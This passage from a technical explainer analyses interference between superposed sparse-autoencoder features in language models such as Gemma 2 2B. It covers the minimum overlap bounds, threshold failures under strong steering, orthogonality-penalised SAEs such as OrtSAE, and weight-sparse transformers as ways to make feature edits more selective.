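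Dividing by n gives the average total leak per feature, (n − d)/d. Dividing by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the typical (root mean square) overlap:

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the SAE that Miller and colleagues used has 65,536 features. The typical overlap is therefore at least √(63,232 / (2,304 × 65,535)), or about 0.0205. If we push one feature by one unit, the squared changes in the other features' readouts sum to at least 63,232/2,304, or about 27.4, on average over the features. The table shows how these minimums depend on the number of features in 2,304 dimensions.

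| Features | Typical overlap | Total squared leak per unit push |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 4,608 | 0.0147 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0183 | 3.3 |
| 65,536 | 0.0205 | 27.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0208 | 433 |

Beyond a few tens of thousands of features, adding more barely changes the typical overlap between two features, but the total interference keeps growing because steering along one feature affects the readouts of more other features.

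Separate readers can't lower this total if each must return 1 for its own feature. The matrix RᵀW then has n ones on its diagonal and rank at most d, which is enough to give the same minimum. Shi and colleagues derive a much smaller minimum error for readers without that requirement, but those readers reduce the leaks by shrinking every reading. In the ideal arrangement of 65,536 features, each reader would return only 3.5% of its own feature's value.

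Training can still influence how the interference is distributed among features. Shi and colleagues describe a measure of capacity that, for directions of length 1, equals 1/(1 + the feature's total squared leak). The capacities add up to at most d. A model could therefore give 100 features a dimension each, free of interference, and pack the remaining 65,436 into 2,204 dimensions. Their average total squared leak would rise only from 27.4 to 28.7. Protecting 1,000 features this way would raise the average for the others to 48.5. Toy networks do reserve dimensions for their most important features, so it would be useful to know whether language models do the same for behaviours such as refusal.

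Interference also depends on a model's width, meaning its number of dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that when a model packs in many more vectors than it has dimensions, the squared overlap between two vectors falls in inverse proportion to the width. Four families of open language models followed this pattern. Doubling the width should therefore roughly halve the squared overlap between two features, but a feature's total squared overlap with all the others falls only if the number of features grows more slowly than the width.

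### From leaks to behaviour

A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically overlaps with any given feature by 0.0208, almost the same as the minimum of 0.0205. A random push therefore interferes with features about as much in total as a push along a feature must. Ong and colleagues found that random pushes had almost no effect, so this minimum interference seems to do little by itself at the strengths they tested.

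One reason is that only a few features are active at once, so a threshold can remove most leaks. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove this for toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with features that are either 0 or 1. If the directions are spread evenly enough and the expected number of active features is at most of order d/log n, the output shows exactly which features are active, with high probability. If the output has to be correct for every possible combination of active features, the limit falls to order √d, even for the best arrangements. This limit is lower because leaks in the worst combination all have the same sign, whereas leaks from a random set of features partly cancel.

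Garg and colleagues reach a similar worst-case limit when the reader and the feature can have different directions. They prove that the width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active features, and that adding a threshold to each reader barely changes this. For 2,304 dimensions, √d is 48 and d/log n is about 208. These numbers are only rough guides because the theorems leave out constant factors, but they are in the same range as the 20 features per token that Miller and colleagues' SAE allows.

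Thresholds that work on ordinary text can fail under steering. Suppose 20 features have a value of 1 and later layers filter out readouts below 0.5. Suppose also that the overlaps between features have a typical size of 0.0205 and are distributed like those of random directions. The table shows what happens to the other 65,000 or so features when we also push along one inactive feature.

| Size of the push | Typical leak into an inactive feature | Inactive features raised past 0.5 |
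|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.14 | about 9 |
| 10 | 0.22 | about 840 |
| 20 | 0.42 | about 7,600 |

Interference can thus stay negligible up to some strength and then rise quickly. Forced leaks could explain the sharp drops in accuracy that Soo and colleagues and Anthropic found at high steering strengths. The drops could also come from activations leaving their usual range.

No threshold can separate two combinations of features that give the same activation. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. Each pair overlaps by −0.5, and a ReLU recovers any feature perfectly when it is the only one present. But the three directions add up to zero, so if the first two features are present with a value of 1, adding one unit of the third makes the activation zero. Every later layer then receives the same input as if no feature were present.

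Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) measures how much interference matters in a small trained model with one layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The paper rewrites the model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Many of these connections exist only because the tokens, positions, features and outputs all share the same 256 dimensions. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

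Most of the connections hardly affected the output. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats (about a 1% rise in perplexity), and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. But the researchers measured these effects on ordinary text, where a connection can be harmless because other parts of the model outweigh it, or because its target is never plausible when its source is active. Steering can activate the source in other contexts, where the same connection might change the output.

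It is also unclear how many features a language model has. Researchers chose the figure of 65,536 as the size of a dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue against treating such a dictionary as a unique and complete list in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared pairs of SAEs and found that only some features in one had close counterparts in the other. Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable, so a single SAE probably misses some of the model's features.

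There is some evidence that a definite list of features exists. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that increasingly large SAEs recovered a growing set of stable features in two embedding models. Until we have such a list for a language model, the total of 27.4 applies only to a dictionary of that size. It could be too low if the dictionary misses features, or too high if it splits one feature into several.

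### Retraining a model around a more orthogonal dictionary

The name-swapping experiment by Miller and colleagues builds on a theorem about an idealised model that reads every feature along its own direction. The theorem limits the expected squared difference between the output after a real edit and the output after a perfectly isolated one. If K randomly chosen features are active, each with mean zero and variance σ², the average over features is at most

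½‖A‖² L (Kσ² + δ²)

where L is the average total leak per feature, δ is the size of the push, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the map from features to outputs can amplify a change. The term Kσ² covers interference that is present even without an edit.

This is an upper limit, so low overlap guarantees a small error, but high overlap need not cause a large one. The limit is also very loose at the strengths used for steering. For the experiment's push of 200 units, with unit directions, L = 27.4 and ‖A‖ = 1, it exceeds 500,000, although the squared difference between two sets of probabilities can never exceed 2.

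The experiment had four steps:

1. Take an existing SAE for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and train it further on mathematics problems, with a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder vectors. Each training step computes the penalty on 1,024 randomly chosen features.
2. Freeze the decoder and insert the SAE after layer 13 of 26, so that everything passing to later layers goes through it.
3. Fine-tune the model around the SAE with LoRA, on the same kind of problems.
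4. Ask the model to solve problems about a man with a common first name. Whenever the feature for that name is active, switch it off and add 200 units of the feature for another name.

The strongest penalty raised the share of answers with the new name from 62.2% to 74.9%, without a significant loss of accuracy on GSM8K. In one case, the researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with a feature for aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem.

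Two other measures compare the answers with and without the swap. "Text kept" is the share of the original answer that reappears in the same order (higher is better), and "feature change" is the difference between the SAE features active in the two answers (lower is better). Miller and colleagues also swapped animals and locations.

| Penalty | Names, text kept | Names, feature change | Animals, text kept | Animals, feature change | Locations, text kept | Locations, feature change |
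|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

For names, both measures improved slightly at the strongest penalty but got worse at the weaker ones, even though these reduced overlap. For animals, the model kept more of its text at every penalty, and accuracy after the swap was 72.5% with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.8% with none. For locations, no penalty helped the model keep more of its text.

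Miller and colleagues trained one SAE for each penalty, and their error estimates cover variation between test problems but not between training runs, so some of the irregularity in the table could be chance. The feature measure could also fall without any reduction in interference, because two answers have fewer ways to differ when there are fewer features. The SAE trained with the strongest penalty used only about two thirds as many features as the one trained without a penalty. Storing fewer features also lowers the forced minimum, so the strongest penalty may have reduced overlap partly by cutting the number of features.

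The task is an easy test of side effects because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, changing a man's name doesn't change the answer to an arithmetic problem. They did not test whether the swap affected behaviours such as flattery or refusal. They also fine-tuned the model on mathematics alone, so GSM8K accuracy doesn't show whether the model lost other abilities when its activations had to pass through 20 features per token.

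A smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B supports the main result. The new name appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the old name appeared less often with the two strongest penalties. Arithmetic accuracy seemed lower with those two penalties, but the difference was within the margin of error. Reduced overlap therefore probably made it easier to insert a chosen concept, but the evidence that it protects other concepts is weaker.

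### Changing only the dictionary

Making the SAE's directions more orthogonal takes much less compute than changing the model. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) randomly divides the decoder vectors into blocks of 8,192 at each training step. Within each block, it penalises the square of each vector's highest cosine similarity with any other vector. The table compares the result with a standard SAE (BatchTopK) and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. All three have 65,536 features and use layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The last column scores how well removing SAE features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property, such as gender when it predicts a profession.

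| SAE | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Variance explained | Removal of irrelevant property |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 84.3% | 0.308 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 83.6% | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 81.1% | 0.385 |

If 65,536 directions in this space were random, the average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour would be about 0.09. A shortage of dimensions therefore doesn't force most of the close overlap in the standard SAE. OrtSAE removed much of that overlap while explaining almost as much of the variance.

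Edits became only slightly more selective, if at all. At layer 12, the score for removing an irrelevant property was 6% higher than for traditional SAEs, but the RAVEL score for changing one fact without changing related ones was about the same. The Matryoshka SAE removed the irrelevant property best, despite having more overlap than OrtSAE. These results make sense if the penalty mainly changes how the SAE describes the activations. The model still stores and reads its features the same way, so a more orthogonal description can't remove interference between them.

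### Using more dimensions and fewer connections

A model could also avoid forced interference by having a dimension for every feature. To do this for 65,536 features, Gemma 2 2B would need a residual stream 28 times as wide. It would then need about 800 times as many weights, because the size of a typical weight matrix grows with the square of the width.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make models wider without adding nonzero weights by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight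 sparsity*, this method is a straightforward way to make sure that no interference weights remain.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The part for the quotation mark task had only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

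*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on three language tasks, mostly confirmed that the circuits were smaller, but also found that the search for them can produce misleading results. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, with over 95% accuracy. Some nodes also had a different role in the extracted circuit than in the full model. The circuits' small size is therefore imperfect evidence that the model keeps its features separate.

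The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary models. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that had other uses, although less than in ordinary models.

To apply the method to an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps between the two sets of activations. They changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. Both tests measured only the intended change, so they don't show whether edits found this way have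 fewer side effects than ordinary steering vectors.
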